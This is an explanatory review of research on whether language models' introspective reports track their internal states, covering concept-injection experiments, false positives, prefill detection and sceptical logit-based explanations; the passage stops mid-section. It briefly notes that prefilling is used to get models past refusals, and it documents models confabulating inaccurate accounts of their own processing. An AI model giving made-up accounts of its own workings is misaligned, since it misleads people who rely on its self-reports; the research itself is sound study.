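# How reliable language models' introspective reports are, and whether they improve with capability

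## What an introspective report is and how one is tested

A language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. If a user asks it what it is thinking about, how it solved a sum or how sure it is of an answer, it will usually reply fluently in the first person. The reply is an introspective report if it is about the model's own internal state at that moment, as in "I am thinking about bread". "I am a language model" is not an introspective report, because the model learned it as a fact and would say it whatever was happening inside the network.

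Since late 2025, researchers have been testing whether models' introspective reports depend on the internal states they describe. In the best-known tests, they deliberately change a model's internal state and then ask the model about it. Some models correctly name the change in a minority of attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this shows a real but unreliable capacity for introspection, or whether something in the network reacts to the disturbance in a way that falls short of introspection. Both interpretations concern what information reaches the report and by what route, and neither depends on whether models are conscious.

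### Why conversation cannot settle it

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people's inner lives. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and under revision it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no way of doing. The description would suit a human poet, and the model presumably learned it from human accounts.

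Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, gave general reasons to distrust what a model says about itself. Its statements may imitate its training text. They may also reflect later training in which human raters score the model's answers, since raters can reward or penalise claims of feeling. A model's denial that it has inner states is therefore no better as evidence than a description of them.

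A language model can produce the same sentence about itself either by drawing on its internal state or by merely continuing a familiar kind of text. The second case is called confabulation, a plausible account of one's own state that is not based on that state. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know independently what the state was, and the surest way to know is to put that state into the model deliberately.

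### What there is to report on

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This list, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose residual stream holds 5,120 numbers per token and passes through 64 layers. Layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention, so a token's numbers can reflect all the text before it. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final token into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

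A model's activations are all the numbers it computes between receiving its input and producing its output, and "internal state" in this literature mostly means activations. Users see only the output text.

The difference between a base model and an assistant also matters for the experiments. Developers first train a network purely to predict text, which yields a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the post-training stages were supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other) and finally reinforcement learning. A base model will continue a conversation as any character the text suggests, and the consistent "I" that answers questions about itself is largely a product of post-training.

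### Injecting a concept

The best-known way to plant a state is concept injection. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The first step is to find the numbers that represent a concept.

Take the word "bread". The researcher gives the model the request "Tell me about bread." and records the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the last token before the reply begins. The network is about to talk about bread at that point, but it is also doing plenty that has nothing to do with bread, such as registering that a user has made a request and that an answer is due. To cancel all that, Lindsey records the same position for 100 baseline words (desks, gondolas, laughter and so on) and subtracts their average:

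v = a("Tell me about bread.") − average of a("Tell me about {word}.")

Here a(...) stands for the recorded activations. The difference v is the concept vector for bread. Injecting it means adding it to the residual stream while the model works on some quite different text:

h′ = h + αv

The letter h stands for the residual stream at the chosen layer, α for the injection strength, and h′ for what the next layer receives. In an invented example with three numbers instead of thousands, the activations for bread are (3, 1, 4) and the average is (1, 1, 2), so v is (2, 0, 2). Injecting v at strength 2 into a stream of (5, −1, 0) gives (9, −1, 4). Every later layer works from the altered numbers, but the prompt is unchanged. The experimenter therefore knows what was injected, and the prompt contains no clue to it.

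Lindsey concedes that the vectors may carry other meanings for the model, so v may not mean only "bread". There are also several ways to compute such a vector. For some demonstrations, Lindsey subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on another that differs in a single respect, such as whether the text is in capital letters. Rubin and colleagues record activations on the concept word itself, in the sentence "Here is a word: bread", and subtract the average for 99 other words.

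They also rescale their vector, which has length one, by multiplying it by r, the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so that h′ = h + αrv. A strength (α) of 4 then adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation. In Lindsey's experiments, a strength of 4 adds four times the raw concept vector, whatever its length, so the two strengths are not comparable. Rubin and colleagues point out that even after rescaling, additions of the same relative size can disrupt two networks to different degrees.

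The test is a short conversation. The prompt states that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The model is then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, the concept vector is injected from just before the question until the end of the reply. Control trials use the same wording without an injection. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. To pass, a reply must be coherent, affirm that there is an injected thought and name the right concept. The affirmation must come before the concept word or along with it, so a reply that opens with the concept word fails.

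### Four conditions on a report

That last rule follows from Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness, in which the model describes some aspect of its internal state and the description satisfies four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

One test of an introspective report is whether it is accurate, and models often fail it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This is probably because Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing it.

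A model's statement about itself can be true without being introspective. For example, a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned that description in training rather than by inspecting its own architecture. Grounding requires the description to depend causally on the state it describes, so that if the state had been different, the description would have been too. Concept injection tests this directly, because the experimenter changes the state and checks whether the model's answer changes with it.

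Internality requires the influence to run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. One of Lindsey's transcripts fails this requirement. With the vector for "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model first denied any injected thought. It then wrote that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", broke off at the odd word, and only then reported an injection. Anyone reading the output could have noticed the same thing, which is why the grading has a rule about word order.

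Metacognitive representation is the hardest criterion to state and by far the hardest to test. Suppose an injection pushes a model towards the word "love", and someone asks the model what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as nearly any reply would, and the injection then makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate, it depends on the model's state, and that state influenced it from inside the network. But the network may not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love until it produced the word. Lindsey requires an internal state that represents another internal state, something like "this thought is out of place", and that exists before or during the report and causes it.

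This is why, in the main experiment, Lindsey asks the model whether there is an injected thought at all. A push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so the network has to do further processing to give that answer. Lindsey treats a correct "yes" as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, but says the experiments do not show the representation itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that answering the yes-or-no question requires much less. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes some threshold. The rule would catch injections reliably and by a direct internal route, without monitoring internal states as such. They also point out that every task a model performs runs on its activations. A model that labels a film review as negative is reading out its own internal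 state, and nobody calls that introspection. For introspection, they require second-order computation, in which the network represents its own representations as well as using them.

The objection applies only to the fourth criterion. A correct "yes", with no false alarms on control trials, is still good evidence that the report is accurate, grounded and internal. Determining whether it also meets the fourth criterion would require evidence about the mechanism that produces the answer.

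### Looser and stricter definitions

Comșa and Shanahan use a less demanding definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The elephant story fails this test because its six steps most plausibly come from other people's descriptions of writing. In Comșa and Shanahan's example of a report that passes, a model estimates its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The model cannot read the setting, but it can judge whether the text it has just written is conventional or unusual and infer whether the temperature is low or high. A correct answer counts as introspective because the temperature affected the text from which the model inferred it.

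Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with an example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. The person correctly says they have a fever. Their body caused the reading and the reading caused their answer, but this is not introspection, because anyone else who saw the reading could have said the same.

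Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They then ran the temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. When it asked for a "factual" one, they reported a low temperature. A model judging its own sentence did no better than a different model judging the same sentence.

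The definition's clause about compute leaves it unclear who counts as the third party. A researcher who can read activations can often do very well with very little compute. Rubin and colleagues injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the activations. In the finished base model, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model's own answer was right 89.6% of the time. If a researcher with that classifier counts as the third party, then on a strict reading of the definition the model's success would not count as introspection.

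Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, avoid the problem by specifying what the outsider can see. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can reliably recover it because its internal states encode it, but nobody can do so from the input and output text alone. They give the example of hunger, which you can recognize in yourself without watching yourself, while other people have to judge from your face or your words.

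Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, instead define introspection by whether a model could have learned the fact from its training data. A model M1 knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data, does not. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is unlikely to qualify, because the fact is probably in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might qualify, if the training did not include repeated negative feedback on 3-digit multiplication.

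In one experiment, two models, M1 and M2, were trained on examples of M1's behaviour and then asked to predict properties of M1's answers to new prompts, such as whether M1 would complete a number sequence with an even number. When M1 was the open model Llama 70B and M2 was GPT-4o, M1's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate. A suggested explanation is self-simulation, in which the model internally works out what it would answer and then whether that answer has the property.

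*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of introspection by their subject matter. Policy introspection is a model's knowledge of how it would behave, and mechanistic introspection is its knowledge of its own parameters and activations. Lindsey prefers to call the first kind self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to present states.

The definitions classify some cases differently, so two papers can agree on every observation and still disagree on whether a model introspects. If a model guesses its temperature by reading its own sentence, the guess counts as introspection under Comșa and Shanahan's definition. According to Lindsey, the wording of Binder and colleagues' definition does not exclude such guesses either, but Song and colleagues' definition and Lindsey's own do. A model's correct prediction of its own next answer is the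 central case for Binder and colleagues but falls outside Lindsey's topic. The blurted "love" passes Comșa and Shanahan's test, and probably the privileged-access test too if the outsider sees only the conversation. Only a definition that requires metacognitive representation or second-order computation excludes it.

### Detection, identification and the control trials

The injection experiments count how often the model says that a concept was injected (detection) and how often it names the right concept (identification). Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, argue that detection is the more interesting of the two. Adding a "bread" vector late in the network makes the model more likely to output the word "bread", so a correct name may be just a readout of the injected vector. Detection requires the network to respond to whether its state fits the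 context.

Forced identification measures whether a model can name an injected concept, separately from its willingness to say "yes" when asked if it detects one. The researcher writes the start of the model's answer, in which the model reports detecting an injected thought, and the model fills in the concept.

The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model claims an injection, and the false positive rate is the share of control trials on which it does. Neither rate means much alone, as three hypothetical models illustrate.

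| Invented model | "Yes" on 100 injection trials | "Yes" on 100 control trials | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 42 | −2 |
| C | 20 | 0 | +20 |

Model A has by far the highest detection rate, but it answers "yes" nine times in ten whether or not there was an injection. A "yes" from A therefore leaves the chance of an injection at one half, the same as before the question. Model C misses four injections out of five, but all 20 of its "yes" answers are correct.

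Model B closely resembles the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that Macar and colleagues tested. It claimed an injection on roughly 40% of injection trials at all but the highest strength, and on 42.3% of control trials. Model C resembles Claude Opus 4.1, which had Lindsey's best result, with about 20% success and no false positives in 100 control trials. However, Lindsey counts a success only when the model also names the injected concept.

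### Three ways to be wrong

Introspective reports can be unreliable in several ways. The most common failure is missing a state that is present. When a vector for "ocean" was injected, one reply was, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the output, yet the model reported no injected thought. Some misses may occur only because the injection was too weak, but certain concepts go unreported at strengths that are enough for others.

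A model can also report a state that is not there. Lindsey found this in some "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which Anthropic had post-trained to avoid refusals. On control trials, the helpful-only Claude Opus 4 claimed to detect various words, most often "apple" and "elephant".

The remaining failure, invented detail around a correct report, is harder to see. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought and named it, but added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly" in its processing. The experiment can check only the detection and the name, and Lindsey warns that much of the rest may be embellishment. Models sometimes invent the concept too. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

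Misses lower the detection rate and false alarms raise the false positive rate, but embellishment changes neither. A model could therefore score perfectly on both and still be making up most of what it wrote about itself.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people, too, often confabulate the reasons for their own behaviour. How much of human introspection is real is still disputed, and some philosophers and psychologists regard it as an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Researchers still use human self-reports because a fallible report can carry information about the state behind it. By that standard, even frequent errors do not show that a model lacks introspection. Its correct reports also need explaining, since a model might produce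 them without introspecting.

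## The view that models have a real but unreliable capacity

The most direct explanation for a model's correct introspective reports is that the model can introspect but usually fails to. Lindsey made the best-known case for this view in late 2025, based on four experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey stresses that the abilities are "highly unreliable" and that failure is the norm, but still takes the successes as direct evidence that models have some access to their internal states and can report on them.

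The clearest results come from Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives its retirement date as August 5, 2026, and lists more than a dozen newer Claude models. Current models may do better or worse than the numbers below.

### Noticing an injected thought

In the main experiment, Lindsey used the prompt described earlier and 50 randomly chosen words as concepts, including "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread". Lindsey tried layers spread evenly through the network and injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination.

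Opus 4.1 did best, with a success rate of about 20%, when the injection came about two thirds of the way through its layers, at strength 2 or 4.

The 20% figure represents about 10 successes in 50 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 33%. Lindsey also selected the layer and strength that gave the best result, which tends to inflate the number. Even without an exact rate, the successes support a real capacity, because luck is a poor explanation for them. There were no false alarms in 100 control trials, so the true false positive rate is probably below 3%. At 3%, a model would claim an injection by chance once or twice in 50 trials, and it would still have to guess the word.

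The grading was lenient about how the model named the injected concept, accepting closely related words and tentative answers. When Lindsey injected "poetry", the model suggested that the thought was about "language itself, or perhaps poetry?" and added that it might only be imagining an injection. The paper presents this reply as an example of introspective awareness.

### Why the timing of the report matters

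A report fails the internality criterion if the model could have worked it out by reading what it had already written. Opus 4.1 could not have produced some of its reports that way. In one demonstration, Lindsey made a vector from the difference between text in capital letters and ordinary text, and injected it into the model's activations. Without the injection, the model's reply began "I don't detect any injected thought". With it, the reply began "I notice what appears to be an injected thought" and then connected the thought with loudness or shouting. Before the word "notice", the model had written nothing that could reveal the injection, and the prompt was the same in both cases. Only the activations differed, so the information must have reached the answer through them.

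This reply also differs from the blurted "love" in its opening words, because pushing a model towards a concept word does not by itself make it say "I notice". Lindsey therefore finds the noticing harder to explain than the naming of the concept.

Some successes are less clear-cut. The grading model's instructions accept, for example, "I find myself being drawn to the idea of {word}". This reply makes the claim and names the concept together, so an impulse to say the word could explain much of it. Even an immediate "I notice" does not show what the model detected, because the hypothetical rule described by Singh and colleagues, which responds to the overall size of the activations, would also produce an instant answer.

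### Controls for a push towards "yes"

A more mundane explanation is that adding a vector makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, perhaps because it becomes less sure of its usual "no". To test this, Lindsey injected the same concept vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The model did not say "yes" more often. Its replies became incoherent at high injection strengths, but not at strength 2, which is enough for successful detection.

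This rules out a push strong enough to overturn a confident answer, but not a weaker one. The model can confidently answer that Australia is smaller than Asia, whereas the main prompt gives an even chance that "yes" is correct. A vector that slightly reduced the model's confidence might change its answer about the injected thought without changing its answer about Australia.

Alternatively, the injection may make the model inclined to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread is the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the question to invite the model to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread without claiming an injection. Opus 4.1 still detected injections on 18% of 50 trials, close to the original result. Simpler questions, such as "What are you thinking about?", also elicited the injected concept, but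 an inclination to say the word would be enough to explain those answers.

### Which injections the model notices

Opus 4.1 reports some concepts more easily than others. Lindsey tested 50 items in each of five categories: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. The model had some success in every category but did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition". The reason is unclear, but abstract nouns might have longer concept vectors. Lindsey multiplied each raw vector by the injection strength, so a longer vector produces a larger injection at the same strength.

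A comparison with random vectors avoids that problem. Lindsey injected random vectors as long as a concept vector at strength 8, because the model never detected shorter ones. Opus 4.1 reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors had a higher success rate at strength 2, a quarter of that length, even though success also required the model to name the concept correctly. The network therefore responds more readily to some directions than to others, and the size of the disturbance cannot be the whole explanation.

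However, those directions do not have to correspond to recognisable concepts. Lindsey also reversed concept vectors by subtracting them from the residual stream. The reverse of "bread" has no obvious meaning, yet at strength 4 the reversed vectors worked about as well as the ordinary ones. For random and reversed vectors, Opus 4.1 offered words such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", with no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these words, but thinks it may still have detected that something was there.

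This result gives mixed support to the view that models can introspect. It suggests that detection measures more than size, but also that a model can notice an injection without knowing what it is about. In that case, the model has much less access to its own state than a reader would infer from a reply about "constellations" or "poetry".

### How detection fails

How Opus 4.1 failed depended on the injection strength. It typically reported nothing unusual when the injection was weak, but a strong injection could make the concept dominate its response. With a strong "dust" vector, it described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as though it could see one. With "vegetables", it said "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which makes little sense for a language model. With "poetry", it talked about poetry instead of answering the question. At still higher strengths, it often wrote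 garbled text.

Detection therefore works only within a range of strengths, and Lindsey found that the range differs between concepts. This probably explains part of the low success rate, since any single strength will be too weak for some of the 50 words and too strong for others. But some failures occur while the concept is plainly active, so the differing ranges cannot explain all of them.

The "ocean" reply quoted earlier, in which the model denied an injection that was visibly shaping its answer, is the hardest case to reconcile with this view. Lindsey calls such cases clear failures, but adds that the model may have detected the injection while something else, such as a trained tendency to refuse, blocked the report. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for any denial, so it would need support from evidence about what happens inside the network.

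Failures in late layers fit the view better. When Lindsey injected concepts close to the end of the network, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising any injected thought. In the "amphitheaters" reply, it recognised the thought only after writing the odd word. A late injection leaves few layers to process the concept before it affects the next word. If noticing takes extra computation, as Lindsey argues, one would expect the model to mention a late-injected concept before noticing it.

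### Telling an injected thought from the text

Because the concept vectors come from written requests, injecting the vector for "bread" might make the model respond as if someone had typed the word into the prompt. Its report would then be about text it seemed to have read.

To check whether the model confused an injected concept with the text it was reading, Lindsey gave it an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and injected an unrelated concept only on that sentence's tokens. In one conversation, the model had to say what word it thought about when it read the sentence. In another, with the same injection, it had to repeat the sentence. A model that confused the injection with the text should make mistakes when repeating it.

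The repeated sentence had to match the original exactly. To score the other answer, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the word most closely related to it from a list of ten that included the injected concept. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At intermediate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could both name the injected concept and copy the sentence. It again did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the network. All the Claude models tested performed well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

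The injection had evidently not overwritten the text, and the wording of the request determined whether the model reported the text or the injected concept. Lindsey does not find this very surprising. Earlier research had found that representations in middle and late layers are more abstract than the raw words. Attention is divided among many units called heads, so one set of heads could fetch the text from early layers while another fetched the concept from later ones.

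This experiment is weaker evidence of introspection than the main one, because the model can answer correctly by just saying "bread", without noticing anything unusual. The result also depends on the prompt, since the Opus models did substantially worse when Lindsey removed the words "Answer immediately". Lindsey therefore treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists and makes no claim about how general it is.

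### Disowning a word the model did not choose

Users can often write the beginning of a language model's reply and let the model continue from there. This is called prefilling, and people commonly use it to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic trains Claude to resist such tactics, and recognising words it did not write would help Claude do so.

Lindsey again asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but this time filled in the answer with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically answered that it was an accident, which was correct in the sense that it had not chosen the word.

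The model could detect this in two ways. It could compute afresh, from the sentence, that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or it could retrieve information about the answer it had been going to produce. Some of that information may still be available, because a model keeps the results of its computations on earlier tokens and draws on them through attention.

To tell these apart, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled answer. The text of the conversation did not change, so a model that relied on the text alone should still have disowned the word. But across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4.1 disowned the prefilled word less often, claiming instead to have meant it.

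Several controls support the idea that the model consults an earlier intention. Lindsey injected an unrelated concept to confirm that the effect depended on a match with the prefilled word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the injection had not simply replaced what it read. In the most telling control, "bread" was injected after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the follow-up question. This had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word for the model to treat the word as intended. If having "bread" active anywhere made the model more likely to accept the word, the late injection should have worked too.

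The model's new answer is false, because it never planned to say "bread", but the error shows that the answer depends on a stored state that the experimenter can change. Opus 4.1 also invented explanations for why the word had come to mind, and in the "bread" example the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it. A single reply can therefore contain an answer that depends on the model's internal state and a reason that the model made up.

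In a follow-up study, *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar dependence without using concept vectors. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and prefilled the reply with "Haggis is". When asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, the model usually said yes. They then replaced its stored computations on the request with those from a different request, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The visible conversation stayed the same, but the model stopped flagging the prefill.

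The researchers made this swap for five topics in which short prefills reliably triggered a report. Before the swap, the probability that the model would answer "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. The swap also worked in reverse. When the model had freely chosen a food and the researchers swapped in the haggis request, it wrongly reported a prefill. They produced this error in all eight topics they tried, although they had to make the swap at different moments.

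The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. This suggests that the model compares its answer with the earlier state only when someone asks. Prefills also make the model less certain about what comes next, even when no one asks about them, but this seems to be a separate process. Swapping only the directions that represent surprise and uncertainty did not change the verdict, while swapping everything else was enough to reverse it.

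The follow-up has a less introspective explanation. Swapping the stored computations on the request changes the model's record of the question as well as any plan it had formed. "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, so the model might only be checking whether the answer suits the question. But haggis also suits the original request for a food, and the model flagged it anyway. It must have had some information about what it would have said, but it could have worked that out afresh from the request. Lindsey's injection experiment gives clearer evidence on this point, because the model could still copy out the sentence.

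Models can also recognise inserted text by other means, such as its style. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that the later Claude Opus 4.5 flagged inserted text that opposed its preferences in 9–35% of cases, with no false positives. It did so partly because the style did not match its own. Style cannot explain why an earlier injection made Opus 4.1 accept the inserted word "bread", since the word was the same with and without the injection.

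### Thinking about a word on request

In the remaining experiment, Lindsey injected nothing and asked for no report. The model had to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and to write nothing else. A second version of the prompt instructed it not to think about the word. Lindsey recorded the activations as the model wrote the sentence and compared them with the concept vector for the word, using a measure called cosine similarity:

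cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in h and v, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the earlier invented example, the stream (5, −1, 0) has a similarity of about 0.69 to the concept vector (2, 0, 2). After the injection, the stream is (9, −1, 4) and the similarity rises to about 0.93.

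Opus 4.1 represented "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about aquariums than when told not to, though even in the second case the representation was slightly above zero. Across a larger set of words and sentences, the strength varied widely and often spiked on particular tokens with no obvious pattern. By the last layer, the representation had faded to the level of unrelated words, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote.

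Incentives worked about as well as instructions. Lindsey told the model that if it thought about the word, it would be rewarded or punished, or the researcher would donate to charity or to terrorist organizations. Placing the word in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none, so the model was responding to more than the word "don't".

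None of this requires introspection. The experimenter reads the model's state from outside and the model never describes it, so there is no report to assess for accuracy or grounding. Any model that reads the word "aquariums" will represent aquariums to some degree, and attention will carry some of that representation to later tokens. An instruction to think about the word could mark it as a topic that deserves more attention, as a request to write about aquariums would. Lindsey suggests this explanation and says that the ability may not involve introspective awareness. All the Claude models showed the ability, regardless of how capable they were. The experiment is evidence that models have some control over their internal states, but not that they can report them.

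### One general faculty or several narrow mechanisms

Lindsey's simplest explanation for Opus 4.1's results is that the network contains several separate mechanisms, each suited to a narrow task and perhaps borrowed from processes unrelated to introspection. Lindsey does not claim that the model has a general ability to inspect its own thoughts. The layers at which injection worked best provide some evidence for separate mechanisms. Detecting an injected thought and telling it apart from text both worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, which suggests that they share some machinery. Getting the model to accept a prefilled word worked best slightly past the halfway point, and injections at the two-thirds layer were ineffective for this task.

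The experiments also used only one or a few prompts each, in a situation that never occurs in training or normal use. Lindsey's method cannot check whether models have the feelings they sometimes describe, such as the emotional reactions Opus 4.1 claimed to have to injections of the vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation".

Anthropic does not give the public access to its models' activations, so outside researchers cannot repeat the injections on Claude and have had to use open models instead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across a range of prompts. Derek Shiller is more doubtful in *LLM Introspection* (2026). After reproducing the existing tests on many models, Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in open models.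 Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

Such researchers would need to find the mechanism. For injected thoughts, Lindsey suggests a kind of anomaly detector, which responds when activations differ from what is normal in the context. A single layer could detect departures from a fixed baseline by devoting one neuron to each direction it monitors. But what counts as normal changes with the prompt, so the real mechanism must be more elaborate. For prefilled words, Lindsey proposes attention heads that compare the prefilled word with the word the model had been about to produce. These heads would have an obvious use in helping the model predict text and recognise when someone else had written part of its response. It is harder to explain why a detector for injected thoughts would exist. No model encountered concept injection during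 training, so the detector must have developed for some other purpose, which Lindsey does not know.

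## The view that models notice anomalies without introspecting

A model might report anomalies correctly without introspecting, by using a detector that developed for some other purpose. Predicting text well involves noticing what does not fit, such as a misprint, a change of speaker or a word from the wrong topic. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the website LessWrong, grants that models may well recognise odd combinations of concepts in their own processing, since this would help direct later processing. But it argues that several more steps lie between detecting an anomaly and representing it in a form the model can reason about. It also questions why the anomaly would have to be about the model. People wrote most of the text a model learns from, so an oddity is usually evidence about the writer.

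Sceptics disagree about how much models detect. Some think an injection only disrupts the model's answer. Others accept that models detect a disturbance but doubt that they can identify it or distinguish it from an odd prompt.

### A push towards "yes"

The simplest sceptical explanation is that an injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey's control questions are evidence against this, because Opus 4.1 did not start claiming that humans can breathe underwater. But counting answers can easily miss an increase in the probability of "yes" that is too small to change the answer.

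Before a language model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. If L is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, and the model has to give one of those two answers, the chance of YES is

P(YES) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose an injection adds 3 to L on every question. If L starts at −4 on the question about injected thoughts, the chance of "yes" rises from 2% to 27%. If L starts at −10 on "Is the Earth flat?", the chance rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, and an experimenter who counts answers will see no change. These numbers are invented, but a starting point of −4 is compatible with Opus 4.1 giving no false alarms in 100 control trials.

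Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the logits themselves in *Detecting the Disturbance*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They told the model they might inject a thought at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", injected a concept vector on that sentence's tokens, and asked whether the model had detected anything. Then they repeated the injections with factual questions whose correct answer is no.

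With the strongest injection at the earliest layer, L rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The apparent detection in this model was therefore entirely a general shift towards answering "yes".

The result is more useful as a caution about the method than as evidence about Claude. The model's detection accuracy reached 97.3% under Hahami and colleagues' scoring, which corrects for its usual preference for NO. But L, which measures the model's preference for YES over NO, started at −3.96, so a rise of 3.19 still left the model leaning towards NO on average. Opus 4.1, by contrast, said that it noticed something, and the concept it named was usually right.

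Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, made the same comparison in 14 open models from five families, with 50 concepts, seven depths and five injection strengths. On average across the models, an injection moved the detection question only 0.013 further towards YES than it moved the factual questions. But the models differed widely. The detection question moved 4.14 further than the factual questions in Qwen 1.7B and 3.27 further in Llama 3B, but 2.83 less far in Qwen 32B, so a slightly different choice of models could have put the average well above or below zero.

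Sridharan found that how firmly a model preferred one answer before the injection predicted the change in its answer better than which model it was. Answers moved furthest towards YES on the questions where the initial NO was strongest. This suggests that an injection makes the model less sure of whatever it would otherwise have said, rather than favouring "yes" in particular.

To check, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial?" An injection should make the model surer that the Earth is round if injections push it towards YES, and less sure if they reduce its confidence. Several models, including Qwen 235B, became less sure, but others did not fit the loss-of-confidence explanation. Gemma 1B moved towards YES on both kinds of question, and Qwen 14B became more likely to call a trial a control when it contained an injection. Sridharan calls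 these results very mixed and suspects that the reversed detection question confused some models. However, when Sridharan plotted each question separately, the questions' starting points still predicted most of the shift.

A loss of confidence can at most bring L to zero, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so it cannot by itself make a model say "yes" on more than half of its trials. Lederman and Mahowald recorded an average detection rate of 53.9% across 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B at its best layer, so the rate for some concepts must have been higher.

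### Evidence that a push is not the whole story

Lederman and Mahowald also looked for a push toward "yes" using questions much closer to the original one. They told Qwen3-235B about the injections as usual, but then asked questions that should get a "no": whether another model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given Qwen the feeling of having hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

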